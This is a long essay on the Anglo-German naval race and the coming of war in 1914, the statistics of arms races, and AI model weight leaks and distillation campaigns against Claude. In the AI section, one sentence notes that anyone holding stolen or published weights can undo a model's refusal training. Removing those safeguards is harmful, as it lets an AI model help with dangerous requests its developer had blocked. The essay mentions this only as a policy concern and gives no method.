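Grey's speech of 3 August 1914, which appears in The Lonsdale Battalion's *Great Speeches of the War*, asked members to consider British interests, honour and obligations. He insisted that earlier diplomacy left the government and the House free to decide, in a passage that The Lonsdale Battalion reprints separately. He then described the undefended French coast and asked whether Britain could stand aside while a foreign fleet bombarded that coast within sight of British shores. He spent longer on Belgium. Britain's ultimatum the next day demanded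 that Germany respect Belgian neutrality and did not mention the Channel.

Grey also told the House that Britain, with a powerful fleet to protect its trade and shores, would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. He was badly wrong, but his forecast helps explain how ministers could choose war. Risk theory assumed that Britain would hesitate to fight because it might lose too many ships in a battle. In August 1914, however, ministers seem to have thought the fleet was strong enough that joining the war would do Britain fairly little harm, particularly if they expected it to fight mainly at sea. Nicholas Lambert argues that naval planners intended to use Germany's dependence on world trade to bring about its economic collapse. If the German fleet had come closer to parity, the Cabinet might have had more reason to stay out, as Tirpitz had hoped.

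Brose gives naval fears a larger part, arguing that Britain was in a hurry because Germany might scatter warships across the oceans. The emperor's brother, Prince Heinrich, had long favoured this, and a "Detached Division" that included two new dreadnoughts had visited West Africa and South America before returning in June 1914. Its commander claimed that in wartime he could draw ten to fifteen British ships away from home waters. On the night of 3 August the Admiralty ordered the main fleet into the North Sea and sent a squadron led by *Invincible* to Ireland, partly to catch such raiders. These orders show that the Admiralty feared raids, but they came after the Cabinet's pledge to France and Grey's speech, so they bear more on how Britain would fight than on its decision to enter the war.

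### Two battleships for the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire had two powerful dreadnoughts nearing completion in British yards, and its crews had come to Britain to collect them. At the beginning of August the Admiralty seized both ships, which raised Britain's lead over Germany in finished dreadnoughts from 11 to 13 and prevented a possible enemy from getting them.

The Ottoman government had negotiated an alliance with Germany in late July. According to 1914-1918-online, most of its leaders regarded this as protection against Russia and did not want to fight all three Entente powers. Of the three most powerful men in the government, only Enver Pasha favoured going to war at once. Cemal Pasha, furious about the ships, first demanded that Britain repay the £5 million they had cost, then insisted on 9 August that Britain return them if the empire was to remain neutral. Talat Pasha, the third,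 organised popular demonstrations against Britain.

Germany offered to pay for the lost ships if the Ottomans joined the war, and it transferred two of its own, the battlecruiser *Goeben* and the light cruiser *Breslau*, to the Ottoman navy. (*Goeben* was one of the ships whose early contract had alarmed the Admiralty in 1909.) In late October Enver sent them into the Black Sea with two older battleships to bombard the Russian coast, which brought the empire into the war.

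Brose calls Britain's seizure of two Ottoman battleships a major reason for Ottoman entry. Early in October the Russian ambassador in Constantinople reported that it had inflamed feeling in the government and the public against the Entente, especially Britain. But nearly three months passed between the seizure and the Black Sea raid, and the alliance with Germany came first. The seizure probably did more to weaken the opponents of war than to create a war party. With *Goeben*, Enver could then start the fighting before his colleagues had agreed to it.

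### How historians assess the race

Bönker argues in the International Encyclopedia of the First World War that the race was settled almost as soon as it began, that diplomats learned to set it aside, and that it did not cause the decision for war. But he thinks it did lasting harm by making each public distrust the other and leaving less room for diplomacy. Defeat in the race also contributed to a panic among the German elite that Germany would lose its place as a world power, and he calls this panic a necessary condition for the risks Berlin took in July 1914.

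That last claim is stronger than the documents can support. The panic is easy to find in them, but the men who felt it in 1914 talked about Russian soldiers, guns and railways. If Germany had never entered the naval race, Moltke would have faced the same Russian programme. The naval defeat may have deepened a more general feeling that Germany was running out of time, but it is hard to show that the feeling depended on the defeat.

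Brose agrees that the war had many causes, and he attributes Germany's decision largely to the arms race on land. He argues that the naval race widened the war by helping to bring in Britain and the Ottoman Empire. Bönker partly agrees, saying that the German naval challenge influenced Britain's decision. They disagree mainly about how much it mattered to that decision.

In his 1980 history of the Anglo-German antagonism, Paul Kennedy sees the fleet as part of a larger conflict. German industry was growing faster than Britain's, and Germany wanted to change an international order that Britain wanted to keep. 1914-1918-online places Kennedy among the historians who find an indirect connection between naval arms and the war. On his account, the rivalry would have existed without the battleships, though it might have been much less frightening.

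Niall Ferguson and John Charmley argued in the 1990s that Britain should have stayed out of the war. Mulligan's survey in 1914-1918-online summarises their case. Charmley thinks Grey's fear of Germany was unfounded, and Ferguson thinks Grey appeased Russia to protect the empire in Asia and so helped to encircle Germany. Both believe Britain could have lived with a Europe under German leadership. The German fleet weakens this argument, because a Germany that had the world's second navy and had just defeated France would have been much harder to live with than one that had only an army.

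Christopher Clark and Thomas Otte published the two most thorough recent studies of the July crisis around its centenary. Clark blames Grey for putting the Entente ahead of a peaceful settlement and failing to restrain Russia. Otte defends Grey and finds the leaders in Vienna and Berlin reckless. Mulligan points out that they still agree on much, including that no single person or country should bear most of the responsibility, and that separate decisions together led to an outcome few of the decision-makers intended. If they are right, a long-term cause such as a naval race could have made war more likely without making it inevitable.

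### If Germany had not built a battle fleet

If the Reichstag had rejected the law of 1898 and Germany had kept a small navy for coastal defence, the money might have gone to the army. If naval spending had stayed at its 1904 level, Germany would have had another £13.1 million in 1913. That was about a sixth of what it spent on the army that year, and a little over a third of the increase in Russian army spending since 1904. The money would have helped, but it would not have removed Moltke's fear of 1917. Some of it might never have been raised, because many deputies who voted for ships did not want to pay for more soldiers, and the war ministry had long been wary of a much larger army.

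Without its battle fleet, Germany would still have depended on Austria-Hungary as its one reliable ally, and Austria-Hungary would still have wanted to crush Serbia after the murder of the archduke. The German plan to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia did not need battleships. Diplomacy is the most plausible way that the absence of the fleet could have prevented war. Without a naval race, Britain and Germany might have been on better terms, and German leaders might have felt less surrounded.

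But friendlier relations could also have made war more likely. Bethmann Hollweg drew back briefly on the night of 29 July because he thought Britain might fight. If he had been confident of British neutrality, he would have had less reason to hesitate. France and Russia, however, might have been more careful if they had not hoped for British help. There is no good way to measure these opposing effects, so a war between the continental powers in 1914 seems about as likely without the German fleet as with it.

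If Germany had had only a small navy, Britain's entry into the war would have been less certain. France could have protected its own northern coast, even with most of its battleships in the Mediterranean, so the Cabinet would have had no reason to pledge on 2 August to defend it. That pledge was the easiest first step for ministers who disliked the idea of war. Without it, the government might have split or waited longer.

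The invasion of Belgium would probably still have brought Britain into the war, because Britain's concern for Belgium was older than the German fleet. In 1870, when the German states had hardly any navy, William Gladstone's government signed treaties with Prussia and France promising to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded it. Asquith's ministers went back to Gladstone's words from August 1870 when they considered their own duty. A victorious Germany could also have built a fleet later, with French and Belgian ports to use and no serious enemy left on land.

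The risk that a war starts and the risk that it spreads can therefore move in opposite directions. In an invented example, with the German fleet there is a 50 per cent chance of a continental war in 1914 and a 90 per cent chance that Britain would join one, so the chance of a war that includes Britain is 45 per cent. Without the fleet, Germany feels safer about Britain and takes more risks. The chance of a continental war rises to 60 per cent, but the chance that Britain would join one falls to 60 per cent, so the chance of a war that includes Britain falls to 36 per cent.

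British entry brought the dominions and India into the war, and Japan joined within three weeks as Britain's ally. Without a German battle fleet, the Ottoman decision might have changed even more than the British one. The Admiralty would have had little reason to take the two Ottoman ships, and Germany would have had no battlecruiser *Goeben* to offer in their place. Enver would still have wanted to fight Russia, but he would have had a weaker argument.

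## 1918–2026: What research says about narrowed gaps and war

A single war cannot show how often a narrowing gap ends in war. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, was among the first to compare cases systematically. By his count, historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. Most of these wars therefore began without an arms race, but this does not show how often arms races end in war. Later researchers have mostly either compared the total power of rival states or counted arms races, and the Anglo-German case looks quite different depending on the method.

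### Overtaking in national output

Power transition theory, proposed by the political scientist A. F. K. Organski in 1958, is a version of the view that parity makes war more likely. Organski argued that the strongest state arranges international affairs to suit itself, and that a major war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger grows strong enough to contest the arrangement. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler tested the idea on pairs of leading states. They measured power by gross national product, the total output of a country's economy, and counted two states as equal if the weaker had at least 80 per cent of the stronger's output.

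| Relative output of the two states | Cases | Cases with a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

Britain and Germany before 1914 belong in the last row. On the later estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, German output was 72 per cent of British output in 1870, 88 per cent in 1900 and 106 per cent in 1913. Germany passed Britain a few years before the war. At sea it did nothing of the kind. It had 62 per cent as many capital ships as Britain in 1904 and the same percentage in July 1914, so a count of fleets would put the pair in the first row. (Counting unfinished dreadnoughts and ignoring older ships, Germany did reach 90 per cent at the end of 1908, but only briefly.)

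All five wars fell among the ten cases of overtaking. If overtaking made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1.6 per cent. But this calculation treats the five wars as separate events, and one world war can involve several of the pairs of states being counted. With only three separate wars, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Half of the overtakings passed without a major war, so at most the test shows that overtaking makes war possible.

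The American economy passed the British one in the late nineteenth century, and the two countries did not fight. Power transition theorists explain this by saying that the United States was broadly content with the order Britain had built. That may be true, but their theory then depends heavily on dissatisfaction, and a researcher who knows which countries fought can easily find dissatisfaction in those cases. In 1996 Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner suggested treating unusually fast military build-ups as a sign of dissatisfaction. On their approach, Tirpitz's fleet matters more as a sign of what Germany wanted than as a measure of its power.

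Power transition theory also fits the details of 1914 poorly. It predicts that an ambitious rising state will fight the leading state over leadership. Germany had overtaken Britain in output, but its generals wanted war because they feared decline relative to Russia, which they expected to overtake Germany on land.

### Counting arms races

Michael Wallace, a Canadian political scientist, published the first widely noticed statistics on arms races in 1979. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers, in which at least one side had threatened or used force, and checked whether both had been arming quickly beforehand. He measured this by multiplying the smoothed growth rates of the two states' military spending. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

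Critics soon found serious faults. Wallace did not publish his index, and others could not reproduce it. The index also multiplies the two states' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up can score as a race. Two states that each increase spending by 10 per cent score 100, but if one increases spending by 40 per cent and the other by 3 per cent, they score 120. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of opposing states. Germany and Austria-Hungary against Britain, France and Russia make six pairs, so one war can appear in the table six times.

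Paul Diehl tried to repeat the study in 1983, using 86 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He counted a mutual build-up when both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years, and he changed how he entered the world wars in the data. The link between build-ups and war nearly disappeared. A quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, and about 77 per cent of the wars had no build-up before them.

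Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested each of the rival measures of arms races with each of the rival lists of disputes. In every combination, disputes that followed an arms race were more likely to become wars, and leaving out the most controversial pairs of countries from the world wars changed the results little. The table gives her result for Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes between major powers.

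| | Disputes after a race | Became wars | Other disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, about one in four disputes that followed an arms race became a war. Diehl had only 12 such disputes, and three wars out of 12 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent, so he could not show whether races matter. Sample's larger set had 14 wars after races, compared with about six expected if races made no difference. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about three times in 10,000, though this calculation again treats every pair of states in a world war as a separate event.

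On the spending figures in 1914-1918-online, the Anglo-German naval race would not count as an arms race under the 8 per cent rule, because British spending grew too slowly. Germany's combined army and navy spending rose by an average of almost 9 per cent a year between 1904 and 1913, while Britain's rose by less than 2 per cent. For the navies alone, the averages were about 9 per cent for Germany and 3 per cent for Britain. British naval estimates grew faster from 1910 to 1914, by about 6 per cent a year, but that was still below the threshold, and army spending was roughly flat. Britain started so far ahead that even a large number of new battleships raised its spending by only a modest percentage, and a contest over one kind of ship may not show up in a total budget.

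Measures like these also do not account for the size of the gap. Two states can race for ten years and end with the same ratio of forces they started with, as Britain and Germany did in capital ships. A statistical link between arms races and war therefore does not show whether narrowing a gap is dangerous.

### Races that prevented disputes

All three studies began with disputes, so they leave out some evidence for deterrence, namely cases in which a build-up frightened a rival enough to prevent any dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tried to correct this by starting with strategic rivals, pairs of states that regarded each other as threatening competitors, between 1816 and 1993. They then looked for periods in which each rival's arming depended on the other's, whether or not a dispute followed. The R package peacesciencer reproduces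 their list of 71 races in *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry*.

Gibler and colleagues found more disputes and more wars during these races, whereas Tirpitz would have expected fewer disputes. They also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps, and races were still associated with both. This is better evidence against deterrence than the earlier tables.

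A provisional recount along similar lines covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals. Of the 95 that followed a mutual build-up, 20 (21 per cent) became wars in which the two sides inflicted at least 1,000 deaths on each other, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. These figures are close to Sample's. Nearly four in five confrontations after a build-up still stopped short of war.

### Rivalry as a common cause

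States in an arms race are usually on bad terms already. Bad relations lead them both to arm and to fight, so arms races and wars would occur together even if weapons had no effect on the decision to go to war. The invented figures below show how strong this correlation can be. They assume that bitter rivals go to war in 30 per cent of their disputes and other states in 5 per cent, whether or not they are in an arms race.

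| | Disputes after a race | Wars | Other disputes | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Other pairs | 40 | 2 | 760 | 38 |
| All | 140 | 32 (23%) | 860 | 68 (8%) |

Races cause no wars in this example, but the bottom row still looks much like Sample's result because bitter rivals make up most of the racing pairs and few of the others. A treaty limiting weapons would save money here without preventing any wars.

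Crescenzi and Diehl replied to Sample on these grounds in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998). They asked researchers to explain why an arms race would lead to war, and to test whether the connection was direct, indirect or spurious. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl took up the problem in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) by studying arms races as part of the rivalries in which they occur. Researchers still disagree about whether a race makes a rivalry more dangerous or is only a symptom of it.

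Restricting the comparison to rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did, removes some of the problem. But a rivalry can be quiet for twenty years and then turn dangerous, and governments arm when they see that coming. Comparing only equally hostile pairs has the opposite fault of understating the harm a race does, because it leaves out any harm the race did by making the two states more hostile. In the British naval scare of 1909, for example, the race increased the distrust that was supposed to explain it.

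Better data would not solve all of this. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, says research on such pairs has reached a stalemate, because whether two simultaneous build-ups are an arms race depends on motives, which spending data do not record. An article in Military Strategy Magazine explains the build-ups before 1914 mainly by the great powers' attempts to deter and intimidate one another, which makes the race a tool of policy as much as a cause of it. A table that lists Britain and Germany as a race followed by a war also leaves out that they went to war over a continental crisis. Strachan, in *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War*, denies that the naval race by itself produced that war.

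### Spending and conflict since 1948

The most recent large study, Benmelech and Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025), points in a different direction. They combined spending data for 161 countries with a list of armed conflicts since 1948 that each killed at least 25 people a year in battle. They tested whether a country that spends more than usual is more likely to be in a conflict afterwards, after allowing for its permanent characteristics, worldwide trends and whether it was already fighting. They did not try to identify arms races.

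Benmelech and Monteiro found no increase in conflict in the first few years after a rise in military spending. Ten years after a 12 per cent rise, the probability of conflict was about half a percentage point below its average of 26 per cent, a relative fall of about 2 per cent. The reduction was still there after twenty years. Countries that expect a war tend to arm first, which would make spending look more dangerous than it is, so Benmelech and Monteiro think the true reduction is probably larger. Other influences could make the reduction look larger than it is, for instance if a country's economy grew in the same years as its quarrels faded.

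The effect comes mostly from civil wars, which were far more common in these years than wars between states. For interstate conflict alone, the country data show no clear effect. Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries and their combined spending. They again found no significant effect when they counted only direct fighting between the two. When they included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other's enemies, an 11 per cent rise in combined spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower probability of conflict ten years later. They conclude in their summary that higher spending reduces conflict between states, but this result depends on the broader definition and on only 61 conflicts.

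Their results also differed by type of government. After a 12 per cent increase, the long-run probability of conflict fell by 3.6 per cent in democracies and rose by 0.84 per cent in autocracies. They suggest that democracies more often arm to deter, while autocracies more often arm to attack.

These findings conflict with the arms race studies less than they seem to. A country can raise its spending without any rival doing the same, and most of the increases did not resemble the race between Britain and Germany. Combined spending also does not measure the gap, since it rises whether the leader or the challenger builds. And the period begins after the invention of nuclear weapons, which may have made large wars between their owners too destructive to risk.

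Researchers are now trying to improve the measurements. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that missing and inaccurate spending figures threaten existing findings, and they have assembled a new dataset from many sources. Hariri and Wingender's *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), an earlier version of which was titled *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816 2023*, tracks every state's adoption of 31 weapons technologies instead of its spending. Such data reflect the design gap more closely than budgets do, although a state can adopt a weapon without having many of them.

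### When a leader gains by fighting early

Statistical studies have not separated the effect of a narrowing gap from the effect of the rivalry around it. A simple model can at least show under what conditions a narrowing gap would give a leader a reason for preventive war, even if nobody misjudges anything.

Suppose a leader and a challenger dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. If they fight today, the leader wins with probability *p*, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods. If they wait, the leader's chance of winning falls to *p* − Δ. A war costs the leader *a* and the challenger *b*, so the total cost is *c* = *a* + *b*.

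1. Fighting today gives the leader an expected 2*p* − *a*.
2. If they wait, the challenger can expect 1 − (*p* − Δ) − *b* from a war tomorrow, and will refuse any settlement that gives it less. The leader can therefore get at most *p* − Δ + *b* tomorrow.
3. The most the challenger can give up today is the whole prize, which is worth 1. The best possible peace is worth 1 + *p* − Δ + *b* to the leader.
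4. The leader fights if 2*p* − *a* is greater than 1 + *p* − Δ + *b*. Moving the terms around gives Δ > 1 − *p* + *c*.

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, the shift must be larger than 0.3. Divide the cost equally, so that each side loses 0.1, and fighting today is worth 1.7 to the leader:

| Shift (Δ) | Leader's chance tomorrow | Best peace | War today | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | Peace |
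| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Indifferent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | War |

The challenger would prefer to avoid the war in the last row by promising the leader a larger share later. But the leader knows that the challenger will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Grey and Bethmann Hollweg had a similar problem over which of them should concede first.

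A strong leader is easier to push into preventive war than a moderately strong one. If the leader's chance of winning today (*p*) is 0.9, it can already expect most of the prize, so the challenger has little more to offer today. If *p* is 0.6, the leader would reach the threshold for war only if its chance of winning tomorrow fell to zero. This seems to support the view that preponderance is dangerous, but only when the preponderant state expects to decline sharply.

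The threshold also assumes that the challenger makes the most generous offer it can, and real challengers seldom do. A leader that holds a share *s* of the prize today and gets no further concession fights if Δ > *s* − *p* + *c*. If its share equals its chance of winning (*s* = *p*), the condition becomes Δ > *c*, and the threshold in the example drops from 0.3 to 0.2. Small concessions can therefore prevent some preventive wars. So can anything that makes leaders expect heavy losses from war, but British ministers in August 1914 expected fairly light ones.

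On this reasoning, Britain probably never faced a shift large enough to justify an attack. Even Tirpitz's full programme would have left Britain with three capital ships for every two German ones. If the programme had cut Britain's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.75, the shift would have been 0.15, below both thresholds. These probabilities are guesses, and a count of ships does not translate directly into a chance of victory.

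The strike discussed in 1904 and 1905 also would not have met another condition of the model, that the winner keeps the prize in both periods, because Germany could have built another fleet after losing the first. If winning in the first period had no effect on the second, the leader would be better off with the best peace, however large the shift in power, because fighting for the first period's prize can never be worth more than receiving it without a fight.

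### Paying to undo the shift

This simple version leaves out Britain's option to build more ships. Suppose the leader can pay *k* today to keep its chance of winning at *p* tomorrow. The challenger then gains nothing by waiting, so it will no longer give up the whole prize today to avoid a fight. It will accept peace only if the two periods together give it at least its expected payoff from war now, 2(1 − *p*) − *b*. That leaves the leader with at most 2*p* + *b* − *k*.

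The leader does better by outbuilding its rival than by attacking when 2*p* + *b* − *k* is greater than 2*p* − *a*, or *k* < *c*, meaning that the extra building costs less than the war would cost both sides together. In the example with a shift of 0.4, a leader that can undo the shift at a cost of 0.05 gets up to 1.85, compared with 1.7 from fighting and 1.6 from accepting the decline. If undoing the shift cost more than 0.2, war would again be its best choice.

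Building more ships can also be worthwhile when there is no danger of a preventive war. With a shift of 0.2, accepting the decline is worth 1.8 to the leader and undoing it is worth 1.9 − *k*, where *k* is the cost of building, so the leader should build if *k* is less than 0.1. A leader that orders more ships may therefore be protecting its share of later settlements without planning to attack.

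Staying ahead cost Britain little. By Skold's figures, its naval spending rose during the race by less than 1 per cent of national income, and a war with Germany would plainly have cost far more. Britain also had the money, the shipyards and enough warning to respond. Moltke's position in 1914 was worse, because a leader that cannot restore its margin can only accept the loss or go to war. The Reichstag had passed a very large army bill in 1913, but the Prussian war ministry had blocked the three extra army corps that the general staff wanted, and Moltke expected Russia's expansion to put victory out of reach within a few years.

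One payment may not be enough, because the challenger can respond by building more ships. Germany tried this in 1912 but could not afford to continue while also paying for a larger army. Between two equally rich rivals, payments of *k* might continue until their total exceeded the cost of a war.

The leader also has to act on an estimate of Δ, and the Admiralty's 1909 forecasts were much too high. In the example, a leader that mistook a shift of 0.2 for one of 0.4 would start a war it should have avoided. Britain could still respond by ordering ships, so its error cost it money. The extra battleships are recorded as part of an arms race, as are German and Russian preparations on land, but the battleships restored Britain's margin, while the preparations on land convinced Germany that its lead would not last.

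## 2023–2026: What a rival gains when an AI model leaks

Britain could watch German shipyards and had years to order more ships. An AI model is a file, so a rival could acquire one much faster. The effect on the balance of power would depend on what the file contains and what the rival already has.

### What the file contains

Training a model means adjusting its weights until it gives useful answers. When someone types a question, computers turn the words into numbers and combine them with the weights in many steps. The result is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The computers pick one token, add it to the text and repeat. Computers using an exact copy of the weights make the same calculations, so the copy performs as well as the original.

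The files are large but manageable. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly three trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At two bytes per weight, the file would be about six terabytes. Chinese engineers still had to learn how to build from the stolen stealth-fighter designs, but a model file is a finished product. Running a very large model takes skill and special software, but companies that already run their own large models have both.

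Anyone who holds a model's weights can also alter the model, including by undoing the training that makes it refuse some dangerous requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions this as a drawback of published weights, and it applies equally to stolen ones. The developer can't cut off someone who has a stolen copy the way it can close the account of a customer who misuses its model.

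### What the file leaves out

Models whose developers publish the weights show how much is missing. In a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguished open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code that others need to reproduce or study the model. Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found none that supplied the full account of training data required by the usual definition of open source. (Lambert does list some exceptions, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2.)

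A laboratory that obtained a rival's weights would learn the model's size and internal layout and could train the copy further, but it would not learn which data the rival had chosen and rejected or which experiments had failed, knowledge that matters for building the next model. The research group Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that this is true even of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.AI, which can borrow many ideas from the leaders. The copy would contain the results of the rival's past experiments, but the laboratory would still have to pay for the next ones and find people who can design them.

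A rival that steals an AI model also needs chips and electricity to run it, and can run as many copies as its computers allow. The original developer keeps everything it had before, whereas a navy whose battleship was captured had one fewer ship and its enemy had one more.

### Theft, imitation and release

People often use "stealing a model" for quite different things:

| | What the rival receives | What it still has to do |
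|---|---|---|
| Theft or accidental leak of weights | The finished model, possibly before its release | Find computers to run it |
| Distillation | Answers from a model that the developer offers to customers | Train a model of its own on them |
| Deliberate release of weights | A finished model that the developer chose to publish | Find computers to run it |

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA for anyone to download about a week after Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for it that February. LLaMA is the first entry in Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models. Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, that July. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of the French company's customers had posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model in January 2024. Neither model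 was the best of its time, and both leaks made the weights available to everyone rather than to one government.

A state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to hide the theft, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. But the main American accusations against Chinese laboratories in 2026 concern distillation and the use of banned chips, not the theft of weights.

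### Learning from another model's answers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, notes that laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It objects to competitors distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China.

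Epoch AI calls this use of the word "distillation" inaccurate. In the strict sense, a smaller model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger model assigns to all possible next tokens. Suppose the larger model gives one word a 70 per cent chance, another 20 and a third 10. A customer usually sees only the chosen word, and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate the probabilities. Someone with the weights can calculate them all at once. They can also read any reasoning that the developer hides from customers, and generate as many answers as their computers can handle, without needing an account that the developer could close. A leak of weights would therefore make distillation easier as well.

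In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators the laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. The last column applies that average to the other laboratories, but these estimates are rough because exchanges vary greatly in length.

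| Accused laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens, at 7,700 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | nearly 29 million | 223 billion |

For comparison, Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. On these figures, DeepSeek's alleged campaign was small, though a laboratory can learn a lot from a few well-chosen answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers and write out step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

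Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular laboratories partly by using technical records of the requests, which outsiders can't check. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls on chips. The three laboratories accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In September Anthropic published a report with further accusations. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry as saying that American officials' charges of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law.

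The sharpest dispute was over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the accusation would mean Moonshot had trained a new leading model in 15 days. Other AI experts pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and complained that US officials had offered no evidence.

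Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 was mainly a copy of Fable 5, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used distillation at all. Developers can train on another model's answers in the last stage, when most of the work is finished, and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot in February of using earlier versions of Claude. The dates are also uncertain. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures that imply Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June, which would have left Moonshot five weeks.

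### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI reports the results of using DeepSeek's R1 as a teacher model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
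| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The model with 7 billion weights scores almost as well as its teacher on MATH, but more than 20 points lower on the other two tests. Distillation would seem nearly equivalent to copying the weights if judged by MATH alone.

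Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a laboratory reach a broad level of ability with several times less computing, but doubts that the saving is as much as tenfold. Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and reasoning ability usually also requires long training by trial and error, which the follower has to do itself. A developer can also keep its best model private, which leaves competitors with no answers to train on but would not protect it against theft of the weights.

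Recent events suggest that distillation helps a rival substantially. The Business Times reported in late November 2026 that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame foreign restrictions. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, so the safeguards had slowed its work but not stopped it.

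Ideas also spread without access to a model. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in 2024, several laboratories produced their own within months. But Epoch AI estimates that even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept advancing. A rival with a copy of the weights could use the trained model without that delay.

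### How many months behind?

Researchers usually estimate the gap by taking a follower's score on a set of tests and measuring how much earlier a leading model first reached it. Most of the estimates below cover open-weight models from any country, but they are a fair guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 also scored higher than Alibaba's closed models.

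| Source | What it compares | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models, by the length of task they can complete | about 4.4 months |
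| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open models, cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | All Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the comparison of countries comes from its data on American and Chinese models. Semafor reports a similar cyber estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute, of four to seven months.

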